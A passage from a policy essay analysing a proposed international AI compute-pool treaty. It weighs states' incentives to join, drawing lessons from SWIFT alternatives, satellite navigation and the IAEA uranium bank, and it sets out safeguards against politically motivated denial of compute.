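2. The hegemon makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank must pay, and change its mix of services if told to, or lose the global service.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and then do their business.

A bank earns profit V with both services and V° with only the domestic one, so it will pay up to V − V° to keep the global service. The hegemon therefore demands exactly that amount, which leaves the bank with V° however useful the global service is.

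Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100 and V° is 60. The hegemon takes 40, and the country keeps 60. The country's government can't keep any of the gain from the global service, so it focuses on raising V°. It bans the global service and subsidises the domestic one, which improves as more local banks use it, until V° reaches 70. The country is now 10 better off and the hegemon has lost 40, so their combined total has fallen from 100 to 70.

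In the basic model, every country does this, and the global service loses all its foreign users. Clayton and colleagues prove that every country would have been better off if the hegemon had not coerced anyone and nobody had needed a defence. Each government also ignores the harm it does to other countries when its banks leave. The global service becomes less useful to them, which gives them a stronger reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

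The hegemon ends up with nothing, so it can gain by limiting its own freedom to coerce. If it makes a binding promise to take no more than 10% of V, a country that uses the global service keeps 90, which is better than the 70 it would have alone, and the hegemon gets 10 instead of zero. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly serve this purpose, and that a powerful state accepts rules because they help it keep its customers.

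The promise has to be believable, though. Clayton and colleagues think the American and Chinese governments have both become less committed to the old international rules, and that this is one reason many countries are now reconsidering how much to depend on the two countries.

Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is an extreme result. It follows from assuming that the hegemon takes the entire gain, and their more general model produces only a tendency toward separation. They also find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches control of a whole market. Controlling 95% of a supply gives it much more power than controlling 85%, because the 10% difference can be enough to sustain a medium-sized country. Modest diversification could therefore make states much more secure without breaking up the world economy.

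The model measures power much as the leverage formula does, by the gap between what a state has inside and what it would have outside. Its account of the harm from fragmentation fits a compute pool less well. Maravia's departure would reduce safety, since more chips would escape supervision, but it would not slow anyone else's training run.

Timing also matters more for compute than in the model, where governments can build an alternative and keep it. A compute treaty might forbid new chip technology or require inspections of every new cluster, so a government that expected to join would have a reason to build its own capacity before signing. Long negotiations over a pool could therefore speed up the chip purchases that the pool is meant to control.

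### Russia, China and Europe try to bypass SWIFT

Russia's central bank created a messaging system called SPFS in response to the Western sanctions of 2014, eight years before SWIFT disconnected any of the large Russian banks. The model predicts that states will prepare early in this way. But SPFS remains small, with 573 participating organisations in mid-2026, down from 584 in 2024, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The number of messages fell by 11% in 2025, which the central bank attributes to several large banks temporarily moving their traffic to its payment system.

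Few foreign banks use SPFS. Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025) reported 177 foreign participants in 24 countries. Western governments have worked to keep the number low. In June 2024 the EU banned EU banks operating outside Russia from using SPFS, and that November the US Treasury warned that it might treat joining as a "red flag" and penalise banks that did so. If a state builds an alternative, its opponent may also be able to deter others from using it.

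China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, is far larger. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing a Bloomberg calculation, reported that CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (*CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动*, 2026). People's Daily Online (2026) reported that CIPS had 1,853 participants at the end of August and that about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions made payments through it.

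These totals make CIPS look more independent of SWIFT than it is. Only its direct participants, 211 of the 1,853, can send payments with CIPS's own messages. Steil, in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, cites an estimate that about 80% of CIPS payments needed a SWIFT message in 2022. He infers that this share has since fallen, because the number of direct participants has grown by nearly 40% since 2024 while the yuan's share of SWIFT payments has dropped. FXC Intelligence (2026), a market-data firm, says CIPS is growing but still relies on SWIFT for a large proportion of its messages.

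CIPS also carries few payments, although they are large. FXC Intelligence counted about 36,000 transactions a day in March 2026, which was then a record month by value. SWIFT was already carrying around 18 million messages a day in 2016. One payment can take several messages, but that explains only a small part of the difference. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6–7% when CIPS and transfers within banks are included, compared with 3–4% in SWIFT's data. The dollar accounts for about half of the payments on SWIFT.

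Fear of sanctions explains only part of this growth. The ifeng report cites a Goldman Sachs finding that bond investment makes up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions, more than any other use. China now settles 30% of its goods trade in yuan, up from 13% in 2019, and would probably want a good system for these payments even without the threat of sanctions. Sanctions do seem to have some effect. FXC Intelligence links the March 2026 peak to the American attacks on Iran, after which demand for yuan to pay for oil reportedly rose. By May the average daily value had fallen from 920 billion yuan to 674 billion.

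The European attempt failed almost completely. Germany, France and Britain set up INSTEX in January 2019, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (Associated Press, 2023) describes it as a complex barter-type system. It was meant to match payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. A European company buying Iranian goods would pay another European company selling goods to Iran, and their Iranian partners would settle up the same way.

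INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000 in March 2020, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. Its ten shareholder states voted to dissolve it three years later. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany said Iran had blocked every later proposal for political reasons, even though European exporters wanted to use the system. According to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune, Iran's foreign ministry replied that the Europeans had never put any money or long-term credit into it.

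Both complaints can be true. A barter system needs goods moving in both directions, and Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its sanctions waivers. Without oil sales, Iran had few exports to offset its imports, and the ten governments behind the payment channel could not create the trade it needed.

### Satellite navigation and enriched uranium

*Sovereign by necessity?* uses satellite navigation to argue that the possibility of denial is enough to make states build alternatives. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China each developed a system of their own, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. The paper stresses that Europe built its own system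 despite decades of alliance with Washington, and concludes that a single supplier's assurances are never fully credible, even to allies.

The motives were more mixed than this suggests. The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellites in 1982 as a military system, and it would hardly have relied on American satellites to guide its weapons, whatever assurances it was given. European governments wanted independence from GPS, but they also wanted work for their space industry and a system under civilian control. Still, Galileo is probably the best evidence that friendly states will pay a great deal to avoid depending on an ally, since Europe could already use GPS for free and it worked well.

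States that built their own satellite navigation systems could still use GPS. Most smartphones now use several systems at once, and the extra satellites make their location readings more accurate. States with their own data centres could likewise join a shared compute pool and use both, if the treaty allowed it.

Iran's experience with Eurodif is closer to a compute pool because it involved a shared facility. Eurodif, a European company, enriched uranium at a plant in southern France. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government acquired an indirect stake of about 10% and lent $1 billion towards the plant, which entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to supply it. The two countries settled the loan dispute in 1991, but Iran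 never received any fuel from the plant.

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on enrichment abroad. The argument has some force. Iran owned part of the company and had lent it a large sum, but the plant was in France, and Iran's stake did not get it any uranium. Rosatom similarly lost its contracts at FAIR even though it kept its shares.

But Iran had broken off its side of the deal first, and it may also have wanted enrichment at home because the same technology can produce material for bombs. Other shareholders, such as Belgium, kept receiving fuel from Eurodif for decades and did not conclude that sharing was a mistake. One government's bad experience may do little to put off states that expect better treatment. But it can give the excluded state an argument that it will use for the next 40 years, and inspectors may struggle to tell whether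 that argument is sincere.

### Why most states stayed in SWIFT

SWIFT's membership is the strongest evidence against mass departures. FXC Intelligence counts more than 11,000 institutions on the network, about as many as in 2016, although SWIFT has since suspended Iranian banks under American pressure and disconnected several of Russia's largest banks. China, which has the most developed alternative, still uses SWIFT heavily. Most governments seem to have concluded that they were unlikely to be cut off, or that leaving would hurt them more than the risk of staying.

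Continued membership in SWIFT is encouraging for a compute pool, but it is limited evidence. A bank can use SWIFT and CIPS side by side, so a state can stay in SWIFT and keep CIPS as insurance. The MIRI draft would bring almost all of a member's advanced chips under the treaty, including those it had bought as insurance. Most banks also joined SWIFT before it was used for sanctions, and staying with a familiar service is an easier decision than handing control of one's chips to a new body.

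The evidence from payment systems and satellites does not support the model's extreme prediction. States that feared denial built alternatives but generally kept using the shared system as well. Russia and Iran, whose banks had already been cut off, moved furthest away from SWIFT. Members of a compute pool would probably do the same if they could keep some capacity of their own. If they had to commit all their capacity to the pool, they would face a starker choice than states did in any of these cases.

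### National AI programmes before and after June 2026

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models led to many speeches about AI that countries control themselves. But *Sovereign by necessity?* lists large national AI programmes that governments had already planned or started by the middle of the year, so not every programme was a response to the directive.

| Government | Plans in place by mid-2026 | What they still depend on |
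| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models, a five-gigawatt campus, about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | The state-backed company HUMAIN, with over $100 billion planned and a target of 2,200 megawatts | American rules on technology |
| European Union | InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, including for four to five "gigafactories" | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
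| India | Sarvam models for Indian languages, a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and compute as a fallback | Global supply chains |
| Kenya | A data-centre campus powered by geothermal energy | Foreign platforms and hardware |

Fear of denial was one of many reasons governments had for these programmes. India wanted models that work in its own languages, and Kenya wanted to earn money from its geothermal power. But the chip controls of 2022 and the three-tier rule of January 2025 had given governments reason to worry about denial long before the directive.

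In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told EU leaders that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The mid-year plans had called for four to five. She presented them as part of a wider push for technological sovereignty, which the EU had been pursuing for years, so the directive may have sped up the expansion without being its main cause. Sergey Lagodinsky's call for pooled compute is even weaker evidence of the directive's effect, because one member of parliament cannot commit any money.

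Money alone would not make these states independent, because a government can spend heavily on protection against Washington and still need its permission to use what it has bought. In an index by the Center for a New American Security, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, about 70% of the national AI projects tracked involved a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* makes the same point about Canada, which has committed $2 billion to national AI infrastructure even though American cloud companies, subject to American law, operate key facilities.

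Some states may turn to Chinese AI instead. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted soon after the directive that countries afraid of losing access would probably do so. Chinese models also carry a political risk. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes reports in July that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A US ally that had adopted these models in case Washington cut off access could then face American pressure to drop them. For this reason, the paper advises governments to keep their own copies of the models they rely on, along with the chips to run them.

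### Allies, rivals and non-aligned states

America's close allies would probably join and build some capacity of their own. They have less reason to fear a pool than a simple comparison suggests, because Washington could also cut them off if they stayed out. Suppose Denmark values staying out at 60 but sees a 20% chance that Washington will cut it off, which would leave it with 10. Staying out is then worth only 50 on average, so Denmark would do better to join as long as the chance of being cut off from the pool is below 56%, rather than 44%. But an ally would probably still want a backup, as Europe did when it built Galileo despite having access to GPS.

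The stakes are higher for China, which has a lot of compute at home and could find losing the use of it during a war disastrous. If China valued membership at 100, staying out at 80 and a wartime cut-off at −100, it would join only if it put the risk of a cut-off below 10%. Joining could still be attractive for two reasons. First, under the MIRI draft, China can refuse American training runs in return, which should make the United States hesitate to refuse Chinese ones. Second, there will be no treaty without China, because the United States will not accept limits if China stays out. China would then face an unrestrained race, and a government that considered such a race very dangerous would value staying out at far below 80.

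Iran has neither advantage. Its banks have already lost access to SWIFT twice. If Iran put the chance of a cut-off at 90%, membership would be worth 19 to it on average. That is slightly less than the 20 it would have as an outsider without new chips, so it would stay out even under heavy pressure. It might join if members increased the pressure, but they could then expect it to hide whatever it could. Russia would probably reason much the same way unless it obtained a veto.

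Non-aligned states, those in neither the American nor the Chinese camp, vary widely. India could hold out for good terms, as it did over nuclear technology. Poorer countries with few chips have little to lose, so A is already low for them without any pressure, and they might join readily. Their main worry may be that the pool will never give them much. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026) notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. It argues that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

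Stauffacher points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and many governments in the Global South think that this help fell short. A similar shortfall in compute would make states less willing to risk being cut off. Suppose a poor country values staying out at 20 and being cut off after joining at 10. If the pool delivers access worth 100, the country should accept a risk of up to 89%. If it delivers only 30, the threshold drops to 50%. Failure to deliver the promised access could therefore keep such a country out as effectively as a serious threat of denial.

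His own proposal would require much less of these states than the MIRI draft does. The binding rules would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones, and countries would regulate everything else themselves. Few governments outside the United States and China could reach that level. A state that joined would give up little and would lose little if it were denied compute, so fear of denial should hardly affect its decision. But algorithms keep improving, so a limit that high may not cover dangerous systems for long.

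### Joining while keeping a reserve

A state could join the pool without trusting it completely if it kept enough capacity of its own to survive a cut-off. Just Security suggests the International Energy Agency as a model. Industrial countries created it after the 1973 oil crisis, and its members must hold emergency oil stocks and act together when supplies fail. They still buy oil on the world market, but an embargo would not hurt them immediately.

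In the joining formula, a reserve lowers the value of membership if access continues and raises it if access is cut off. Suppose Maravia's reserve lowers the first value from 100 to 95 and raises the second from 10 to 40. With A, the value of not joining, at 60, the highest risk of a cut-off at which Maravia would still join rises from 44% to 64%. Reserves could make states more willing to join, although a suspicious partner might take them as a sign that the owner was preparing to leave.

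A useful reserve need not be very large. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a state could run capable models for its government and critical services on its own infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Training frontier models would cost billions, and more each year. For Maravia, a modest set of chips and a few stored models would protect the hospitals but would not be enough for its researchers to train frontier models.

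States could also hold reserve compute in each other's territory. In February 2025 France and the UAE agreed on a one-gigawatt data centre for the UAE in France and on "data embassies" for storing information under special legal protection. Such an arrangement gives a state a second place to run its workloads if the first one closes, although the second host could also cut off access.

A government that keeps a compute reserve has to go on buying chips because they become obsolete, whereas stored oil keeps for years. If it buys the chips from American companies and lets them run its data centre, it may lose the reserve on the same day it is cut off from the shared pool.

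The treaty might also limit the size of the reserve. Under the MIRI draft, a reserve of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would be inspected like any other cluster. The other members could legitimately object to a reserve that could train advanced models without anyone's consent, because it would defeat the purpose of the pool.

The dominant members of a compute pool might also have a less legitimate reason to keep Maravia's reserve small. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, the hegemon pushes other countries to use less of their domestic service, because it can demand more from countries with weaker alternatives. The pool's dominant members would have the same incentive, and they could always say that the reason was safety.

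## Safeguards against political denial and what they cost

A treaty's approval authority must be able to refuse a member's workload to enforce any limit on dangerous training, but governments may use that power to punish the member for something else. Safeguards can limit the authority's discretion or give the refused member other options, but nearly all of them would also help a state that deserved its refusal. How much enforcement members should give up depends partly on whether they want to abandon political exclusion at all.

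### Should members keep the power to exclude an aggressor?

Suppose Maravia seizes its neighbour's island, and its army uses pooled compute to plan supply routes. The neighbour, which is also a member and helps pay for the machines, would hardly be satisfied that the army's workloads had passed every safety test. Serving an army at war can also endanger the pool. Stauffacher reports that in June 2026 attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. Banking, payments and transport then failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

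Denial is also milder than force. Members can reverse it within hours, and it destroys nothing directly, though it could harm hospitals that lose their models. Governments that gave up this option might not respond to an invasion at all, or might choose a more harmful measure.

The case against exclusion is that the pool exists to support safety limits, and those limits require rivals to take part, including unpleasant ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls for governments to have assurance that nobody is training frontier models in secret, and an excluded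 Maravia would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors. Members could still stop buying its oil or freeze its banks' assets without removing any chips from inspection.

Exclusion could even lead to force, because a state that ran a refused job anyway would expose itself to the MIRI draft's Protective Actions.

Political exclusion would also weaken the authority's credibility. Stauffacher argues that safety rules should depend on what a system can do, not who built it, because rivals can agree to rules that apply identically to all of them. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks such an agency would need almost every party to trust that it cared only about the facts. He adds that the real IAEA largely has this reputation, yet Iran was still bombed. So a neutral inspectorate can produce credible findings and still have little influence on what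 governments do.

The case against exclusion is persuasive when states keep their chips at home under inspection, because an excluded state still has its chips. The case is weaker for a joint development project, because a partner that leaves may take little hardware with it, and the remaining members have a fair claim to decide whom they build AI for.

Members could instead refuse all military workloads, whoever submits them. Maravia's army would lose access while its hospitals kept it. But computing capacity is interchangeable, so Maravia could move its hospitals' work to the pool and give its own chips to the army. The rule would also apply to every other member's military. That might be acceptable at a joint facility, but not under the MIRI draft, which covers nearly all of its members' advanced chips. The United States and China would be very unlikely to agree to keep AI out of their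 own militaries.

If members insist on political exclusion, they could at least require a large majority and a public statement of the reason. Governments with enough votes would then not need to invent a safety problem, though those without enough would still be tempted to.

### Chips at home, or in one another's territory

If a state keeps its chips on its own soil, no foreign host state can order an operator to stop serving it. This is the strongest protection available to a state that already has chips, but it does not help a state that rents all its compute.

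Home storage also leaves the authority with little physical control. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s process 8-bit numbers at half of peak performance. At that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. On-site inspectors would notice, but they could not stop the run if soldiers kept them away from the switches. A run a hundred times larger, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would take almost four months, which gives other governments time to respond. Home storage therefore makes it very hard to prevent small violations, but only somewhat harder to prevent large ones. Remote off-switches would restore both the authority's control and the chokepoint.

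Members could also host one another's chips. Suppose five states each hold a fifth of every member's compute. If one of them cuts Maravia off, Maravia loses only a fifth of its capacity. If Maravia is also a host, it can respond by cutting off the compute it holds for that state. The purpose would be to give each host something to lose, whereas Plan A's data centres in third countries are meant to be easy to destroy.

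This arrangement works best between states of similar size that belong to different camps, because five allied hosts would probably all deny access on the same day. It can also give an untrustworthy government far more chips than it would otherwise have. Maravia needs 64 chips for its X-ray model, but if it hosted a fifth of a 100,000-chip pool, its police could seize 20,000. With those it could reach the training limit in about 14 hours.

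Spreading compute over more sites also makes inspection harder. The MIRI draft forbids members to use too many locations to monitor, and its technical body can order a member to merge sites. A state that had spread out its compute to protect against denial might have to consolidate it again. The strikes in the Gulf give governments a reason unrelated to sanctions to want several sites, but each new host country could also be drawn into a war.

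### A closed list of grounds, and a deadline

The MIRI draft lets an inspector stop a training run by not signing. A better rule would let the authority refuse only on grounds listed in the treaty, such as a run above the size limit, a forbidden technique or a proven breach by the applicant. The authority would have to give its reason in writing. If it did not respond within 30 days, the applicant could begin, so a hostile government could no longer block a run by staying silent.

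The draft contains a hint of such a rule. Its technical body may exempt medical technology and other activities it considers safe, with a "presumption of approval" for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Maravia's X-ray model looks like an ideal candidate for an exemption. But either the United States or China can veto it, and the draft does not make clear whether their inspectors would still have to sign.

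A closed list of safety grounds is risky because its drafters cannot foresee every danger. Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for defining AI broadly: if the treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might develop a method it did not cover. Developers could exploit gaps in the list in the same way. One remedy is to let the authority pause a run on an unlisted ground for 30 days, or longer if members vote to extend the pause. The draft already handles emergency changes to its thresholds this way. An opponent could abuse the pause to delay a run by a month, but not to block it permanently.

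Approval by default can also let applications through unread when inspectors have too many to review. Suppose they can examine 20 applications before a 30-day deadline. A state that files 60 could get 40 approved unread, including one that inspectors would have refused. The authority could limit how many applications each member has pending, or stop the clock while documents are missing. But stopping the clock would again let officials delay approval, this time by repeatedly asking for more documents. Allowing them one such request per application would be a reasonable compromise.

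Whether the authority's silence should count as approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly blocking an X-ray model makes patients wait longer for a useful tool, but if the authority wrongly approves a run that leads to superintelligence, then by the reasoning behind the draft nobody could correct the error. Members could therefore accept automatic approval for narrow models up to, say, 10²³ FLOP and require a signature above that. Maravia's run, at half that size, would qualify for automatic approval.

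Neither the list nor the deadline prevents pretexts. Any workable list would have to keep "insufficient access to data," and an inspector could still apply it more strictly to Maravia than to an ally. Giving the inspected state a say in who inspects it might help. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection to approve the team for surprise inspections of suspected sites. The same rule for training approvals would let Maravia reject its rival's inspector, but it would also let a state that is cheating reject any competent inspector.

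### Hiding who is asking

An authority could hide applicants' identities from reviewers, much as examiners often mark papers without seeing the students' names, so that reviewers could not punish a state unless they recognised it some other way. An intake office would remove the applicant's identity and pass on the code, a description of the data and the planned amount of compute.

The MIRI draft sends inspectors to the site, so reviewers would recognise the applicant almost at once. An inspector reading Maravian hospital records in Maravia's capital knows whose model it is. Even without a visit, reviewers could often guess, because few states would be training large models under the treaty.

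Anonymity also removes useful evidence. A state that once hid chips deserves closer scrutiny than one with a clean record, but reviewers cannot tell them apart. A reviewer who sees ten harmless-looking applications may not realise that they come from one government and together make up a forbidden project. The intake office could flag both problems, but then its staff would have the discretion that anonymity was meant to take away from the reviewers.

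Blind review could still work for narrow technical questions, such as whether a piece of code contains an unapproved training method. It could also serve as an audit. The authority could give reviewers old applications with the names changed and see whether the answers change too. This applies the earlier test for political denial, whether another state with the same workload would have received the same reply. But the audit needs many cases. If reviewers refused 10% of applications from friendly states and 30% of those from rivals, 20 applications from each group would produce about two refusals and six refusals respectively. That difference could easily arise by chance, so a biased authority might go undetected for years.

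### A guaranteed minimum, and the uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Members could promise one another a minimum amount of compute that no vote could take away. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that states without frontier AI negotiate guarantees of access, among other measures. The best precedent is in nuclear power, where countries without their own enrichment plants worried about losing their fuel. Iran's officials had long cited Eurodif, the French plant that never delivered their uranium, as a reason to enrich at home.

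In 2003 the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a system to assure countries of reactor fuel so that they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. About a dozen proposals followed, according to Rauf (2015). In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel reserve owned by the IAEA, if others contributed $100 million. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit, approved the reserve in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed to host it.

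The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for ordinary reactor fuel. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. Rauf puts it at about three reactor reloads, a tiny amount compared with the more than 380 that commercial suppliers deliver each year. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that donors gave $150 million, enough for an estimated 20 years of operation. Deliveries began 13 years after Buffett's offer. The first uranium arrived in October 2019 and the rest that December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019).

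As Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, explains, the bank is a last resort. The IAEA sets these conditions for a member state that wants fuel:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its power plants.
- It cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The agency's latest report found that it had not diverted declared nuclear material.
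- The Board is not considering any issue about its compliance with inspections.
- It has an agreement that places all its nuclear material under inspection, including the fuel it would receive.

The state must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The state may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and never for a military purpose. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's export controls.

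The most interesting rule for designers of a compute pool is the one on who decides. Governments set the conditions in advance, but the IAEA's director-general, rather than a vote of governments, determines whether each request meets them and keeps the Board informed. This is close to having a civil servant apply a closed list. One condition still leaves room for politics, because a state fails it if the Board is considering a compliance issue, even if the Board has not found a violation. Governments that wanted to keep a state from getting fuel could try to keep its case open.

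Some supplier governments also threatened the guarantee by seeking a right to consent before the IAEA passed on uranium they had supplied. The agency's staff objected because a supplier could then have blocked the deliveries that the bank existed to make. Rauf argues that the agency should buy only uranium free of such conditions, but the model contract he describes still subjects the fuel to the IAEA's obligations to the states where it originated. A compute pool would face the same problem with American chips because Washington now sets conditions on who may use them abroad.

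The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant that houses it, that no state has requested uranium from the bank since it opened. Supporters can see this as success, because a supplier gains little by withholding fuel that the customer can get elsewhere, but a commercial market that works well would also explain it. No director-general has had to release fuel to a country that a major power wanted to punish, so the bank shows that governments can agree on a guarantee but not that the guarantee would hold.

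The bank is also one of several such safeguards. The IAEA points to Russia's reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, and Rauf adds separate American and British schemes. A country in a dispute with Washington might still get fuel from Russia, or the reverse. Similarly, several compute guarantees from rival powers would protect a state better than one guarantee from a pool they ran jointly.

The comparison with nuclear fuel fails in one important respect, because computing time cannot be stockpiled. Enriched uranium keeps for many years, a reactor runs for a year or more on each reload, and the supplier cannot switch off fuel it has already delivered. An unused hour of computing is lost, and an operator can stop a guaranteed service at any moment. A state can, however, store chips and finished models, so the nearest equivalent to a fuel delivery would be a delivery of hardware.

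Guaranteeing 64 H100s to each of 100 small states would not be very expensive. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $2 million per state, or about $200 million in total. The uranium bank bought its stock once, but chips last around four years, so keeping up the guarantee for 20 years would mean buying them five times, for about $1 billion before power and buildings.

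Chips are also more dangerous to hand out than reactor fuel. Power-plant uranium needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while chips used to read X-rays can be switched to a forbidden training run the same day. A run on 64 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The guaranteed chips would therefore need inspectors with some power to act.

Every guarantee also softens legitimate penalties. In the earlier example, Maravia had no chips of its own and lost 2,400 units of value during a two-year cut-off. A guaranteed 50 units a month would halve that loss, whether its opponents were punishing it for the island or for a hidden data centre. Members could suspend the guarantee after a proven breach, but they would need someone both sides trusted to determine whether a breach had occurred. A guarantee that covered only running finished models would weaken enforcement less.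 It would keep hospitals running while the authority retained full control over new training.

The IAEA says that its bank does not affect any member's right to build its own fuel plants. States gave up nothing to get this insurance. Under the MIRI draft, members would give up unsupervised use of their large clusters, so they could reasonably ask for a much larger guarantee than three reloads of fuel.

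### Legal immunity for the operator and its staff

Immunity would protect the operator of a joint facility from the host state's courts and officials. If the host's parliament banned services to Maravia, the operator could lawfully ignore the ban. The host could not prosecute the staff for continuing to do their jobs.

Under the agreement that Rauf describes, the IAEA owns the uranium bank's stock and has jurisdiction and control over it, though the stock sits inside a Kazakh plant. Kazakhstan leases the building to the agency for one euro a year and remains responsible for safety and security, but the plant's workers may enter without permission only in an emergency. The agreement took nearly three and a half years to negotiate and lasts for ten. A host can end a fixed-term agreement politely by declining to renew it, much as CERN could end its cooperation with Russia.

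Kazakhstan is also landlocked, and the usual route to a port runs through Russia. The IAEA therefore made a separate agreement with Rosatom, under which Russia may not interfere with the shipments, tax them or restrict them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that the Kazakh supplier's share of the uranium, 28 of the 60 cylinders, was enriched in Russia. A compute facility would need similar promises about its electricity, data cables and spare parts, because a host could fully respect the operator's immunity and still let the power company disconnect the building.

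Immunity from the host does not protect the pool from other governments. In 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks under pressure from Washington, even though the law where SWIFT is based favoured the banks. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues in relation to the June 2026 directive that companies plan for a supplier's technical failures, but a supplier cannot fix a withdrawal required by law. Every member, not only the host, would have to promise not to penalise the operator, its staff or its suppliers for running an approved workload. A government that had imposed sanctions on Maravia might find this the hardest promise to keep, because it would have to exempt the pool from its own law.

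Withholding money is a less visible way to apply pressure. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget, so either the United States or China could leave the technical body short of funds by withholding its share. The uranium bank's donors paid in advance, which was feasible because the bank is cheap. Donors are unlikely to prepay 20 years of funding for a laboratory that costs €30–35 billion in its first three years.

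Immunity weakens enforcement because it protects bad operators as well as good ones. If a technician sold Maravia's hospital records, the patients might be unable to sue. If the facility's managers hid a forbidden training run, the local police could not search the building. The treaty could let members waive immunity in such cases. It could also copy the Kazakh rule on emergencies and let the host enter when there is immediate danger, but a hostile host would then look for an emergency to justify entering.

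### Leaving with one's chips

The MIRI draft requires a departing member to give up its large clusters. If members could keep their clusters when they left, a state that lost access could at least return to the position of an outsider. In the joining formula, C would move closer to A, and cautious governments would have less to fear from signing.

Letting members leave with their chips would weaken the treaty's enforcement more than any other safeguard. A government could join, buy chips while sales to members were presumed approved, and then withdraw. With 1,000 H100s it could reach the training limit within 12 days. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after it had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They compare the danger from even one superintelligence built outside the agreement to that of an all-out nuclear war, and anyone who shares this view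 will not accept a right to leave with thousands of chips.

A smaller right may be negotiable. A departing member could take only the chips it had brought, receive their value in money, or keep them if inspections continued. The last option requires the smallest concession from the other members, who mainly need to know what the chips are doing. It would also give the departing state less than it wanted, since a rival's inspectors would remain on site.

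The right to withdraw means little for chips held abroad. Under the draft, a member must announce every transfer at least 14 days ahead, and the technical body must approve it. A state leaving because the authority had treated it unfairly would need the authority's permission to bring its chips home.

### One application that half the members oppose

Suppose the pool has 100 members and 50 of them have imposed sanctions on Maravia over the island. Maravia applies to train its X-ray model on 64 chips. The code contains nothing forbidden, the inspectors have seen all the hospital records, and Maravia has never broken a compute rule.

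Maravia gets its approval if the rules include a closed list of grounds for refusal and a deadline. None of the listed grounds applies, and if the inspectors from the sanctioning states refuse to answer, their silence counts as consent after 30 days. The opponents cannot exclude Maravia openly either, because their 50 votes are one short of a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would leave them 17 short.

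Suppose the pool's main site is in one of the 50, and that state forbids the operator to serve Maravia. The approval is still valid, but it does not give Maravia access to a machine.

| Safeguard | What happens once the host forbids service |
| --- | --- |
| Chips in Maravia | Holds, unless the chips have a remote off-switch or a foreign owner who must obey the ban |
| Sites in several states | Holds if a host outside the sanctions has 64 chips free |
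| Closed list and deadline | Maravia keeps its approval, which does not bind the host |
| Hidden identity | No help, since the operator has to know whom it serves |
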